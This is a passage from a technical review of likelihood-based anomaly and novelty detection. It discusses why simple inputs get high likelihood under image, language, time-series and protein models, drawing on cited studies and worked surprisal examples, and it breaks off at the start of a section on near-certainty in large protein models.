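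### Why simple anomalies look normal

Digits take so few bits in the clothing experiment because most of each picture is plain black background. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that such simplicity largely determines how image models rank whole collections. They trained PixelCNN++, a refined PixelCNN, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. New photographs took 2.21 bits per colour value. Pictures of a single flat colour took 0.25, digits 0.55, clothing 0.83 and house numbers 1.19, while traffic signs took 2.51 and random noise 8.22.

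A more controlled test used images of random noise, averaged over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was one flat colour. Glow, the model from the 2018 house-number experiments, assigned steadily higher likelihoods as the images became simpler.

Serrà and colleagues also measured each image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on photographs, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and file format. For models trained on clothing, it was between −0.75 and −0.78. As an anomaly score for house numbers, PNG file size has an AUROC of 0.077, about as bad as the 0.083 for surprisal under Glow. They suggest that the two scores are almost interchangeable, which is too strong for some of their own image collections. File size reaches 0.41 on faces and 0.36 on traffic signs, while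 Glow reaches 0.62 and 0.61. Glow had learned something specific to the photographs, but large differences in complexity outweigh it.

A short argument explains why simple sequences are cheap under any good model. Suppose a model m behaves partly like a simpler predictor r, in the sense that m(x) is at least w × r(x) for some fixed weight w. Then

−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ r(x) + log₂(1/w)

A mixture model that gives a rule weight w needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits than the rule alone to encode a sequence, however long the sequence is. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives this bound for an idealised mixture of all possible prediction programs. In the file-server log, normal sessions may sometimes contain runs of one repeated event, so the model gives a weight of 1/1,024 to the rule that each event repeats the last with probability 0.99. When a program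 opens 1,000 files in a row, encoding those events then takes at most 10 bits for the weight, about 14.5 bits for the repetitions and about one bit for the first event. This averages less than 0.03 bits per event, compared with 2 bits for a normal event.

Such a rule takes very little capacity. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to the CIFAR-10 photographs, which amounts to predicting each pixel as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Its AUROC was 0.02 on house numbers and 0.77 on faces, compared with 0.16 and 0.88 for PixelCNN++. The reversal can therefore occur without a large neural network, and the more capable model was the better detector in both tests.

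Wang and colleagues also showed that a simple test of the correlations between pixels separates the photographs from the house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95. The usual image benchmarks thus contain large differences in texture, and results on them may not apply to anomalies with familiar texture but unfamiliar content, such as a thief's correctly formatted log entries.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly influences the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer kind of model that generates images by gradually removing noise. The complexity of a single input corresponds to the entropy term in the score gap, but when Kim tested Glow on pure random noise of varying strength, differences in entropy alone could not explain the changes in AUROC. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists shared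 low-level features as one of several competing explanations for the reversal, along with errors in the fitted models and the geometry of high-dimensional densities.

### How the architecture favours shared patterns

Kirichenko and colleagues studied the inner workings of normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow. A flow turns an image into something resembling random noise through a series of reversible steps called coupling layers. In each layer, a small network takes some of the pixels as input and predicts the others. The more accurate these predictions are, the higher the likelihood the model assigns to the image.

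The steps in a flow usually hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. In a flow trained on images of clothing, the networks predicted hidden pixels in images of digits about as well as in images of clothing, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

The researchers then alternately hid the top and bottom halves of the image. A model trained only on clothes cannot infer the lower half of a digit from its upper half, and the first layer predicted it poorly. But the second and third layers reproduced the hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the visible half into the other half, which the later layers then decoded. This mechanism increases the likelihood of any structured image.

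To obstruct both mechanisms, the researchers forced the signals inside each network through a bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 numbers. Narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of the digits but did not change that of the clothing. A standard flow of this type has an AUROC of 0.11 on digits, but with any of the three bottlenecks, the clothing had a higher likelihood on average than the digits. In this case, reducing capacity improved detection because the network had been using that capacity to predict anomalies. The bottleneck also helped with a flow trained on faces, although house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

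The pattern in which a flow hid the pixels affected the ranking even when the flow's total size stayed the same. Of three flows of identical size with different patterns, the one with the standard checkerboard gave digits the higher likelihood. Another ranked the data correctly on average. In that flow, information about a region had to pass through several layers before the model could use it to predict that region.

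A flow can also be trained to separate two collections. With an added penalty for giving house numbers high likelihood, the flow learned to give them very low likelihood and the photographs high likelihood. Faces, which the penalty did not cover, still received about the same likelihood as the photographs.

### A text model that compresses images and speech

Very different kinds of data can share patterns. Delétang and colleagues used language models to compress text from Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Arithmetic coding turns any sequence model into a compressor whose output is almost exactly as long as the surprisal of the data. A compression rate is therefore mean surprisal in another unit, where 100% means 8 bits per byte. In the table, the gap is the rate for images or speech minus the rate for text, in percentage points.

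| Model | Parameters | Text | Images (gap) | Speech (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia only | 200,000 | 30.9% | 194.0% (163.1) | 146.6% (115.7) |
| Trained on Wikipedia only | 800,000 | 21.7% | 185.1% (163.4) | 131.1% (109.4) |
| Trained on Wikipedia only | 3.2 million | 17.0% | 215.8% (198.8) | 228.2% (211.2) |
| Chinchilla | 1 billion | 11.3% | 62.2% (50.9) | 24.9% (13.6) |
| Chinchilla | 7 billion | 10.2% | 54.7% (44.5) | 23.6% (13.4) |
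| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 8.3% | 48.0% (39.7) | 21.0% (12.7) |

Chinchilla is a family of language models that Google DeepMind trained on web pages, books and code. According to the paper's abstract, the largest one compresses images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. It doesn't shrink random bytes (100.8%), so the savings come from real regularities in the images and speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute the compression to large models' ability to adapt to the bytes they have just processed. They consider it possible but unlikely that the training text contained some images or sounds in encoded form.

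Within the Chinchilla family, larger models have smaller gaps, because images and speech gain more from the added size than text does. Among the Wikipedia models, the largest predicts text best but images and speech worst. Its rates above 100% mean that it expands the data, because it gives very low probability to the bytes that occur. The two groups differ in both size and training data, so the table cannot show whether size or training data makes the gap shrink in one group and widen in the other. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) found a similar limit in small models, which failed to beat standard compressors on kinds of data they weren't trained on.

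No model in the table ranks images or speech as more normal than text. Even the largest Chinchilla model needs nearly six times as many bits per byte for images as for text, so a detector could easily tell them apart on average. Some of the extra bits may come from converting pixels into a form that a text model can process. *LUMI* (2026), an image compressor built on a pretrained language model, needs a special interface for this step.

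### Data where the ranking does not reverse

Tables of measurements usually lack the strong local patterns of images. Kim and colleagues found almost no reversals on the 47 tabular datasets, and one of their two explanations for the difference from images is the number of features. If anomalies are more predictable than normal data by a fixed amount per feature, the difference in total surprisal grows with every feature. Most of the 47 datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. But having many features does not by itself cause a reversal, since the flow still reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the dataset with the most features, 1,555.

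The other explanation is that the features of a table are less correlated, so a model can predict less about each one from the rest. Kim and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each dataset, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to specify one example. They cite an estimate of 11 for CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of the 3,072 values in each image. The share is between 39% and 81% for four of the tabular datasets. They add that the share was below one half in 82% of the 28 datasets where the flow did comparatively poorly, ranking third or lower among 14 methods. This is weak support, because their comparison omits the corresponding figure for the 19 datasets where the flow ranked first or second.

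More flexible models did not help on these tables. The main results come from NICE, an early and simple flow, which outperformed the more complex RealNVP on every overall measure.

Anomalous images are also easier to detect when the model receives features that describe the images' content. Kirichenko and colleagues used a network trained to classify photographs to convert each image into 1,792 features, then trained flows on those features. The AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.06 to above 0.99 when faces were the normal data, and from 0.06 to 0.73 when CIFAR-10 photographs were. The original images have 3,072 values, less than twice the number of features, so the lower dimension is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

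Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation*, found no reversal with a sequence model of medical scans. They trained it on 687 head CT scans from patients with brain haemorrhages. One network compressed each three-dimensional scan into 1,573 codes from a set of 256. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learned to predict each code from those before it. The researchers tested it on 47 head scans from a separate dataset and on ten sets of other images, such as CT scans of the liver and MRI scans of the head. The AUROC was 1.00 for all ten. It was also 1.00 for head scans dimmed to 1% of their original brightness, which are almost blank, so simplicity did not make an image look normal here.

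The detector failed on subtler changes, with an AUROC of 0.49 for head scans with faint added noise and 0.55 for scans flipped left to right. A head is nearly symmetrical, so a flipped scan keeps almost every pattern of a normal one.

Graham and colleagues suggest that detectors based on transformers may be less prone to reversals, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of the transformer from two other differences. The transformer received codes that each summarise a block of the scan, whereas the flows and PixelCNN models worked on individual pixels. The normal data were also unusually uniform, because every scan showed a head aligned to the same template. With so little variety, the entropy argument gives no reason to expect a reversal from any model.

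## Broad pretraining and adaptation to context

Most of the models discussed so far learned from a single collection of images or tables. Language models and time-series foundation models are first trained on a broad mixture of sources and then adapted to the normal data of a particular office or factory. The mixture may already contain the behaviour that a detector is supposed to flag. These models also adjust their predictions to earlier parts of the sequence, so the beginning of an anomaly can make the rest of it easy to predict.

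### Anomalies that are normal elsewhere

An exact model of the office's file-server log gives each USB copy a probability of 1/8, so the program that only copies files scores 3 bits per event, compared with 2 for normal activity. Suppose another model learns from a larger pool of logs. Of every 513 sessions, 512 look like the office's, and one comes from a backup program elsewhere that only copies files to USB drives. To predict the next event well, this model has to estimate which kind of session the events come from. A copy is eight times as likely in a backup session as in an office session, so each copy multiplies the odds of a backup session by eight.

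| Copy | Odds before it (backup : office) | Probability of a copy | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 : 512 | 0.127 | 2.98 bits |
| 2nd | 1 : 64 | 0.138 | 2.85 bits |
| 3rd | 1 : 8 | 0.222 | 2.17 bits |
| 4th | 1 : 1 | 0.563 | 0.83 bits |
| 5th | 8 : 1 | 0.903 | 0.15 bits |
| 6th | 64 : 1 | 0.987 | 0.02 bits |

A run of twenty copies has a total surprisal of about 9 bits, or 0.45 bits per event, which is far below the normal mean. Short runs still stand out a little, since four copies average 2.2 bits per event, but five average only 1.8. Office sessions keep at least 512/513 of their earlier probability, which adds no more than 0.003 bits to the surprisal of a whole session. The loss on held-out office data would therefore rise too little to reveal that the detector now misses long runs of copying.

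*Normality Constraint Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about time-series foundation models. These models either forecast the next values of a series or reconstruct a stretch of it, and the usual anomaly score is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width, this score is the same as surprisal, apart from constants. A pattern that signals a fault in one field may be normal in another field covered by the pretraining data, and a model with many parameters can learn the patterns of both fields.

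Zhou and colleagues write the ideal prediction of such a model as an average of the best predictions for each source, weighted by its share of the pretraining data. In the exact formula, the weights also depend on how well each source explains the values seen so far, as in the table above. This correction strengthens their argument, because with fixed weights a source that makes up 1/513 of the data would barely affect the prediction.

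They then derive a limit on the model's error for an anomaly. Call the stretch of data that the model receives the window, and the values it has to predict the target. The argument assumes that for every anomalous window and target, some pretraining source contains a similar pair, with both parts within a distance ρ of the anomalous ones. Three errors then add up:

- The anomalous target differs from the similar pretraining target by at most ρ.
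- The model's error on the pretraining pair is at most δ + ε, where δ is the part of the source that nobody could predict and ε is the model's own imperfection.
- Moving from the pretraining window to the anomalous one changes the model's prediction by at most Lρ, where L is the fastest rate at which its predictions can change with its input.

Together these give

error on the anomaly ≤ ε + δ + (1 + L)ρ

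For example, if ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and L = 3, the error is at most 0.23. More capacity should lower ε, and broader pretraining makes it more likely that some source lies close to the anomaly, which lowers ρ.

This limits only one side of the comparison. If the model's error on normal data is 0.05, a detector can still separate it from an error of 0.23. L may also change as models grow, because a more flexible model may react more sharply to small changes in its input.

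The assumption about similar pairs also requires both the window and what follows it to resemble the pretraining data, and a sudden break in an otherwise normal series may have no counterpart there. *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with MOMENT, a foundation model that reconstructs its input. MOMENT fails to reproduce a single sharp spike, so the spike gets a high anomaly score and the detector finds it.

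### How well time-series foundation models separate anomalies

Zhou and colleagues plotted the scores that several foundation models gave to normal and anomalous readings. For Aurora, a forecasting model, the two sets of scores overlap heavily between 0 and 0.2 on data from a company's servers. For UniTS, which reconstructs its input, both sets also lie mostly between 0 and 0.2 on data from a water-pumping system. When the researchers added a small module that pulls predictions towards the normal data, Aurora's scores for normal readings moved to between 0 and 0.1, and most of its scores for anomalous readings moved to between 0.1 and 0.4.

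The plots show poor separation, but they do not show that broad pretraining caused it. In the researchers' results for SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with simulated attacks, UniTS has an AUROC of 0.23 and TTM, a small forecasting model, has 0.25, so both tend to rank attacks as more normal than normal operation. Pretraining need not be the cause, because the variance of the readings over a moving window of 100 values, a score that requires no training, also has an AUROC of 0.24. The attacks apparently make the signals steadier than usual, and any model can easily predict a steady signal, as with the plain images in the previous section.

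Simple scores also do well across all ten benchmark datasets. Zhou and colleagues ranked twelve methods by measures based on precision (the share of flagged readings that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous readings that get flagged). The moving variance had an average rank of 4.0, UniTS 4.4 and TTM 7.5. Four neural networks trained from scratch on each dataset averaged between 5.1 and 11.2. An unadapted foundation model can therefore be a mediocre detector and still beat networks trained only on the normal data.

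These results give no sign that smaller foundation models detect anomalies better. The three models that Zhou and colleagues describe as lightweight have average scores between 0.19 and 0.22 on their main measure, where higher is better, and the other five have average scores between 0.18 and 0.28. This is weak evidence because the eight models also differ in design and pretraining data.

Yoon and colleagues measured separation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each series, this is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of anomalous readings above the threshold and the share of normal readings above it. It is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. (It ignores the direction of the difference, so a consistently reversed ranking would also count as good separation.)

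| Foundation model | Original | With a memory of normal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| MOMENT | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| UP2ME | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| UniTS | 0.35 | 0.50 |

On a series where the statistic is 0.43, any threshold that catches 60% of the anomalous readings also flags at least 17% of the normal ones. The memory stores typical normal patterns and steers the reconstruction towards them. Yoon and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the memory reduces the original models' over-generalisation, which is their tendency to reconstruct anomalies almost as well as normal data.

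Their ablation, however, complicates the case against pretraining. They compared MOMENT's pretrained network with the same network trained from scratch on the benchmark's training data. Pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.69 without the memory and from 0.72 to 0.75 with it. If pretraining mainly caused over-generalisation, it should have lowered the AUROC, at least without the memory. The network trained from scratch may have predicted normal data poorly, in which case the benefit of fitting that data better outweighed any improvement in predicting anomalies.

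Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of breadth. They fine-tuned each of several pretrained models both separately on each of 32 domains, such as medical or web-service data, and once on all the domains together. The model's size and pretraining were the same in both cases.

| Model | AUROC, one model per domain | AUROC, one model for all domains |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.707 | 0.670 |
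| DADA | 0.729 | 0.700 |
| MOMENT | 0.700 | 0.693 |
| Chronos | 0.658 | 0.655 |
| MOMENT with memory | 0.724 | 0.748 |

All four ordinary models detected anomalies less well after broader fine-tuning, although the drop was very small for MOMENT and Chronos. DADA improved slightly on a measure based on precision and recall. A joint model also has to divide its parameters among 32 domains, so the drop may partly reflect a worse fit to each. Still, Zhou and colleagues' argument predicts this pattern, and the exception is the model with an explicit record of what is normal.

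MOMENT seems to learn little about individual domains from joint fine-tuning. When Yoon and colleagues left out one domain at a time and tested the model on it, the average AUROC was 0.696, almost the same as when the training data covered every domain. The comparison is rough because the two averages may weight the domains differently.

### A model that learns from one system only

Results for a model without broad pretraining look quite different. Koo, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *GT-PSSM*, trained a probabilistic model from scratch on normal records from one system at a time: a water-distribution network, a water-treatment plant, a cluster of eBay servers and a server at another internet company. The model gives a probability distribution for each reading, and its anomaly score is an upper bound on the surprisal.

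Koo and colleagues tested whether a closer fit to the training data made detection worse, as other researchers had reported for models that reconstruct their input. Every five epochs (passes through the training data), they recorded the model's fit and its F1 score for detecting anomalies in the test data. The F1 score combines precision and recall. Fit and F1 generally rose together on all four datasets. The one exception was on the eBay data, where F1 did not rise under a more lenient version that counts a whole anomalous period as detected if the model flags any part of it. In a separate test on the water-distribution data, changing the width of the model's hidden layers made little difference.

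The result is a clear counterexample to the idea that fitting normal data more closely must harm detection. It is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' explanation, because a model trained on only one water network has no other training data in which an attack would be normal. But it doesn't test that explanation. GT-PSSM has a different architecture from the foundation models, and the researchers tracked its fit to training data, not held-out data. They also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set, which an operator without labelled anomalies could not do.

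The scoring also differs. GT-PSSM accounts for how much each reading normally varies, while Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues scored their foundation models by squared error, which can be large even during normal operation, such as when a pump switches on. When Koo and colleagues switched their model to squared error, F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.03 on three datasets and hardly changed on the fourth. Some of the poor separation in foundation models may therefore come from the score rather than from what the models have learned.

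Koo and colleagues discuss another explanation for over-generalisation. A model that receives the values it has to reconstruct can learn to copy them, and copying works as well for anomalies as for normal data. GT-PSSM also receives those values, but has to pass them through a smaller set of numbers, such as 32 for the 112 sensors and actuators in the water-distribution network. This resembles the bottleneck that improved Kirichenko and colleagues' image models, although the size of GT-PSSM's bottleneck had little effect on F1 in the range Koo and colleagues tried.

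### Words that surprise people but not large models

Researchers can compare a language model's surprisal with how long people take to read each word, since readers generally slow down at words that are hard to predict from context. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit…*, Oh and Schuler (2022) made this comparison for 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories on a screen and eye-tracking data from 10 people who read newspaper editorials.

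For each model, they calculated how much adding its surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times that already used simpler information such as word length. Within each family, larger models predicted the text better but the reading times worse. The smallest model in each of the three families, with about 125 million parameters, best predicted reading times for both groups of readers.

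Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible. Names stood out most, followed by other nouns and adjectives. For these words, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in a family's largest model than in its smallest, a bigger drop than for the text as a whole. For modal verbs, such as "can" and "must", the difference was less than 1 bit. People took longer to read the names, nouns and adjectives than the larger models' surprisal would suggest.

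This is partly because the later words of a name are easy to guess for anyone who has seen it often enough. After "Elvis", a language model assigns a high probability to "Presley". Earlier experiments, however, found that people take longer to process names than common nouns. Oh and Schuler suspect that larger models memorise more of these sequences. They cite Carlini and colleagues' finding that larger GPT-Neo models reproduce more of their training text word for word.

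This matters for novelty detection because names and rare terms, such as the names of hosts, files and programs in a log, often distinguish one source from another. If a large model learned the name of a common hacking tool in pretraining, it will assign that name too little surprisal when the tool appears in an office log. However, Oh and Schuler studied ordinary stories and editorials, not anomalies, and reading time doesn't measure novelty. If a larger model lowers the surprisal of names equally in normal and anomalous text, the gap between their scores doesn't change.

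The 17 models differ in more than their number of parameters, and even the smallest was trained on billions of words. To separate the effects of size and training, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best with About Two…*, used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens, and their developers saved copies throughout training.

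Surprisal from most of the Pythia models predicted reading times best after only about 2 billion tokens of training. At that point, model size made no systematic difference. The familiar pattern of larger models doing worse emerged later, strengthened as training went on, and held without exception by the end. It therefore took both large size and a great deal of training text to make the models diverge from human readers.

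Oh and Schuler also trained models smaller than any in the Pythia family, on about 21 billion tokens. They found that larger models predicted reading times better up to a size of two layers and 192 numbers to represent each token, and worse beyond that. Very small models miss regularities that any reader knows, while large models also learn some that few readers know.

When the researchers plotted the fit to reading times against the models' average surprisal on the same text, models of all sizes fell on one continuous curve. This agrees with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that the loss a model has reached matters, rather than its size as such.

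### Learning from the start of an anomaly

Even a name that never appears in the pretraining data soon stops being surprising if the model can copy it from the context. Suppose an intruder connects a computer with an unfamiliar host name to the office network, and the name appears in ten log entries in a row. A model that cannot copy gives the name a probability of about 1 in 4,000 each time, which is a surprisal of 12 bits. A model that can copy has the same surprisal at the first occurrence, but then gives the name a probability of 0.87 at each of the other nine, which is only 0.2 bits each. Its total surprisal for the name is 13.8 bits instead of 120.

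The table compares this session with two normal ones, in which a familiar host name costs 3 bits when it first appears.

| Ten log entries with | Mean without copying | Mean with copying | Maximum, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| one unseen host, repeated | 12 bits | 1.38 bits | 12 bits |
| one familiar host, repeated | 3 bits | 0.48 bits | 3 bits |
| ten different familiar hosts | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

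The intruder's session has by far the highest mean score under the model that doesn't copy, but under the model that copies, it ranks below a normal session involving ten different hosts. The copying model also predicts normal data better, because it saves 2.52 bits on each entry that repeats a familiar host. Comparing losses on normal data would therefore favour the model whose mean score misses the intruder.

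The maximum surprisal is 12 bits for both models, because copying cannot help predict the first occurrence. A harmless session that mentions a new printer once would also have a maximum of 12 bits, so the choice between mean and maximum depends on the kind of anomaly expected.

Longer anomalies are harder to detect by their mean surprisal when the model copies from context. Under the copying model, the host name's mean surprisal over n entries is 0.2 + 11.8/n bits. With a threshold of 2 bits, the detector flags the session if it ends after six entries but not if it ends after seven. Without copying, the mean stays at 12 bits regardless of session length. A longer context strengthens the effect. If the context is reset for each session, the name has a surprisal of 12 bits at the start of every visit by the intruder, but if the context covers several weeks, it may have that surprisal only on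 the first visit.

MOMENT behaves similarly with measurements. Yoon and colleagues gave it simple series with the same shape as the training data but a different average level. They set the threshold for flagging an anomaly at the highest error on the training data. The errors for several series with levels outside the training range stayed below this threshold, because MOMENT reproduced the familiar shape at the unfamiliar level. They also found that in benchmark series, MOMENT caught isolated spikes but missed whole periods at an abnormal level because it reconstructed them accurately.

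The parallel with the host name isn't exact. MOMENT reconstructs a window that already includes the abnormal values, so it doesn't have to infer the new level from earlier readings. A forecasting model does, but it can use the very simple rule of predicting that each value will equal the last one. That rule produces a large error when a fault begins and almost none while the fault continues at a steady level.

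Zhou and colleagues compared Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model, with the last-value rule and two similar rules on 361 series. Chronos detected anomalies better than the last-value rule on 26% of the series and better than the average of the last three values on 24%. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the third rule, which averages the two values on either side of each reading. Chronos may therefore do little more than continue recent values when detecting anomalies, though two detectors can perform equally well without making the same predictions.

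In language models, evidence on context comes from the reading-time studies. Oh and Schuler cite an experiment by Kuribayashi and colleagues, who limited how much preceding text their models could use. Surprisal underestimated reading times for English and Japanese text, but by less when the context was shortened. Earlier text evidently makes words more predictable for a model than for a person, who has forgotten most of it. Delétang and colleagues' explanation for Chinchilla's compression of images and speech also relies on adaptation to earlier input, but they did not measure adaptation separately.

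More context sometimes makes a detector better. MOMENT's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.69 when Yoon and colleagues lengthened its window from 96 to 512 readings. Otsu and colleagues' log detector also did better with some earlier entries as context than with none. Context helps a model predict normal data, and an anomaly that breaks a pattern can only stand out if the context includes enough of the sequence to establish that pattern.

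Adaptation also helps when normal behaviour changes. Yoon and colleagues describe a series that moved to a new level after the training period, although the benchmark labels most of the later readings as normal. A version of MOMENT with a memory kept reconstructing the old level, so its scores were high throughout and the labelled anomalies no longer stood out. The original MOMENT adapted to the change and detected them better. The same would happen in the office log if the company replaced its file server. A model that can copy would give the new server's name a high anomaly score once in each session, while one that can't would raise an alarm at every entry until someone retrained it.

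## Protein models: predicting harmful mutations works best at a middle size

Protein models provide the clearest measurements of performance rising and then falling as model size increases. Developers have released several families of these models in a range of sizes, and laboratories have measured the effects of hundreds of thousands of individual mutations.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a sequence of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 kinds of amino acid. A protein language model learns from millions of natural proteins to predict each amino acid from others in the chain. Evolution tends to remove variants that work badly, so a mutation that makes a sequence much less probable under the model may well damage the protein.

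### How a mutation gets its score

Researchers usually score a mutation by the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(natural sequence)

A score near zero predicts a harmless mutation, and a strongly negative score predicts a harmful one. Researchers check these predictions with deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes thousands of variants of a protein and measures how well each one works, for example by the growth rate of cells that depend on it. The measured quantity is called fitness, even when it is the protein's stability or how strongly it binds to another molecule. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the scores with the order of the measurements. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

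All mutants of a protein share the same natural sequence, so ranking them by LLR is equivalent to ranking them by surprisal, as a novelty detector would. But the task differs from novelty detection because the goal is to rank variants of one protein by how harmful they are, and most of them differ from the natural sequence by a single letter. A harmless mutation that never occurs in nature should get a good score here, even though a novelty detector could rightly flag it.

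### ProGen2: better at predicting proteins, worse at predicting harm

In *ProGen2*, Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues (2022) trained models of four sizes on the same collection of natural proteins. They measured perplexity on two sets of held-out proteins, one of which contained only distant relatives of the training data. They also calculated the average correlation between the models' predictions and fitness across experiments that mostly changed one amino acid at a time.

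| Parameters | Perplexity, held-out proteins | Perplexity, distant proteins only | Correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12.9 | 15.0 | 0.456 |
| 764 million | 11.2 | 14.3 | 0.505 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.1 | 14.4 | 0.485 |
| 6.4 billion | 9.9 | 13.9 | 0.476 |

(The 764-million row combines two models of that size. The one tested on fitness had a context of 2,048 tokens, and the one tested on perplexity had 1,024.)

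The surprisal of held-out proteins fell by about 0.4 bits per amino acid from the smallest model to the largest. The correlation with fitness peaked at 764 million parameters and then declined, but the largest model still did better than the smallest. Because perplexity on held-out proteins was still improving, Nijkamp and colleagues concluded that even their largest model was far from overfitting.

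The peak disappeared in most of their tests on variants further from any natural sequence. The first three rows of the next table give the AUROC for separating better variants from worse ones, and the last row gives the average fitness of the model's 100 top-ranked variants.

| Protein | 151 million | 764 million | 2.7 billion | 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV, a virus shell protein | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
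| Green fluorescent protein | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chorismate mutase, an enzyme | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GB1, top 100 variants | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

Nijkamp and colleagues suggest that small models are especially inaccurate in improbable regions of sequence space, and that extra capacity therefore helps most there. Four proteins are too few to establish this, and the enzyme shows the opposite pattern.

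Training data also mattered. A 764-million-parameter model trained only on antibodies ranked antibodies less accurately than the general model of the same size, even though its training data were closer to the test proteins. Its correlations were 0.37 for binding and 0.66 for other properties, compared with 0.41 and 0.73 for the general model.

### The peak lies at a moderate likelihood

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 154 deep mutational scanning experiments with 486,932 mutations, each replacing one amino acid. It concentrated on ESM2, a family of six models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. ESM2 predicts a hidden amino acid from those on both sides of it, so the chain rule doesn't give the model's probability for a whole sequence. The researchers instead hid each amino acid in turn and averaged the log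 probabilities the model gave to the correct ones. To score a mutation, they hid the amino acid at that position and compared the model's probabilities for the new and the natural one.

Larger ESM2 models gave natural proteins higher probability, but the 650-million-parameter model ranked mutations better than the 3-billion and 15-billion models. Hou and colleagues cite similar results for two other families. In xTrimoPGLM, the 3-billion-parameter model outperformed the 10-billion and 100-billion models, and in ProGen3, the 1-billion and 3-billion models outperformed the 10-billion and 46-billion models.

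The effect is much larger for some proteins. One example is PTEN, a human protein with certain mutations that recur in cancers. Two laboratory experiments measured how PTEN mutations affect cell growth and the protein's stability. The ESM2 model with 150 million parameters reached correlations of 0.55 for growth and 0.46 for stability, while the smallest and largest models stayed below 0.3 in both experiments. The best size for PTEN was less than a quarter of the size that works best on average.

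Hou and colleagues then plotted the correlation for each experiment against the mean surprisal of the natural protein. The points formed a hump that peaked at about 1.7 bits per amino acid, or a typical probability of 0.3 for the natural amino acid. Near the peak, ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well. Larger models give more proteins a mean surprisal below the peak, while smaller models leave more of them above it. The hump also appeared in models with other architectures and in some that take the protein's three-dimensional structure as input, but it was weaker in ProGen3 and RITA, which predict amino acids in order along the chain.

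Viral proteins, which are scarce in the training data, seem to be an exception, because larger models predict the effects of their mutations better. Hou and colleagues found that models give these proteins low likelihoods, so a larger model raises the likelihoods towards the level at which prediction works best. They observed the same for proteins designed in the laboratory.

Proteins with high likelihoods may be harder to predict for another reason, so a hump across different proteins does not prove that the likelihood itself causes the errors. In *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025) came closer to an intervention by training models further without fitness measurements. This improved predictions for proteins that started with low likelihoods but worsened them for proteins that started with high ones.

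Likelihood also varies for reasons unrelated to fitness. Hou and colleagues compared five ESM1v models that differ only in the random choices made during training. For about 10% of the proteins, the mean surprisal differed by more than 0.7 bits between models. For the protein Mafg, the most extreme case, the typical probability of the natural amino acid was about 0.33 under one model and 0.10 under another. Proteins with more relatives in the training data tended to have higher likelihoods, but having many relatives did not alone explain why predictions were poor at high likelihood.

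Adding training data while keeping the model's size fixed has no consistent effect either. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested 14 models from the AMPLIFY family, each trained on a different year's version of a protein database, from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation rose and fell from year to year and never exceeded 0.38. It dropped between 2018 and 2021, while the database grew by a billion sequences. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the whole period. Each model was trained only once, so some of the fluctuation may be due to chance, as seen in ESM1v.

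### How near-certainty flattens the ranking

The largest models have the opposite problem to over-generalising. They assign almost all probability to the natural sequence, so they mark nearly every mutation as harmful.

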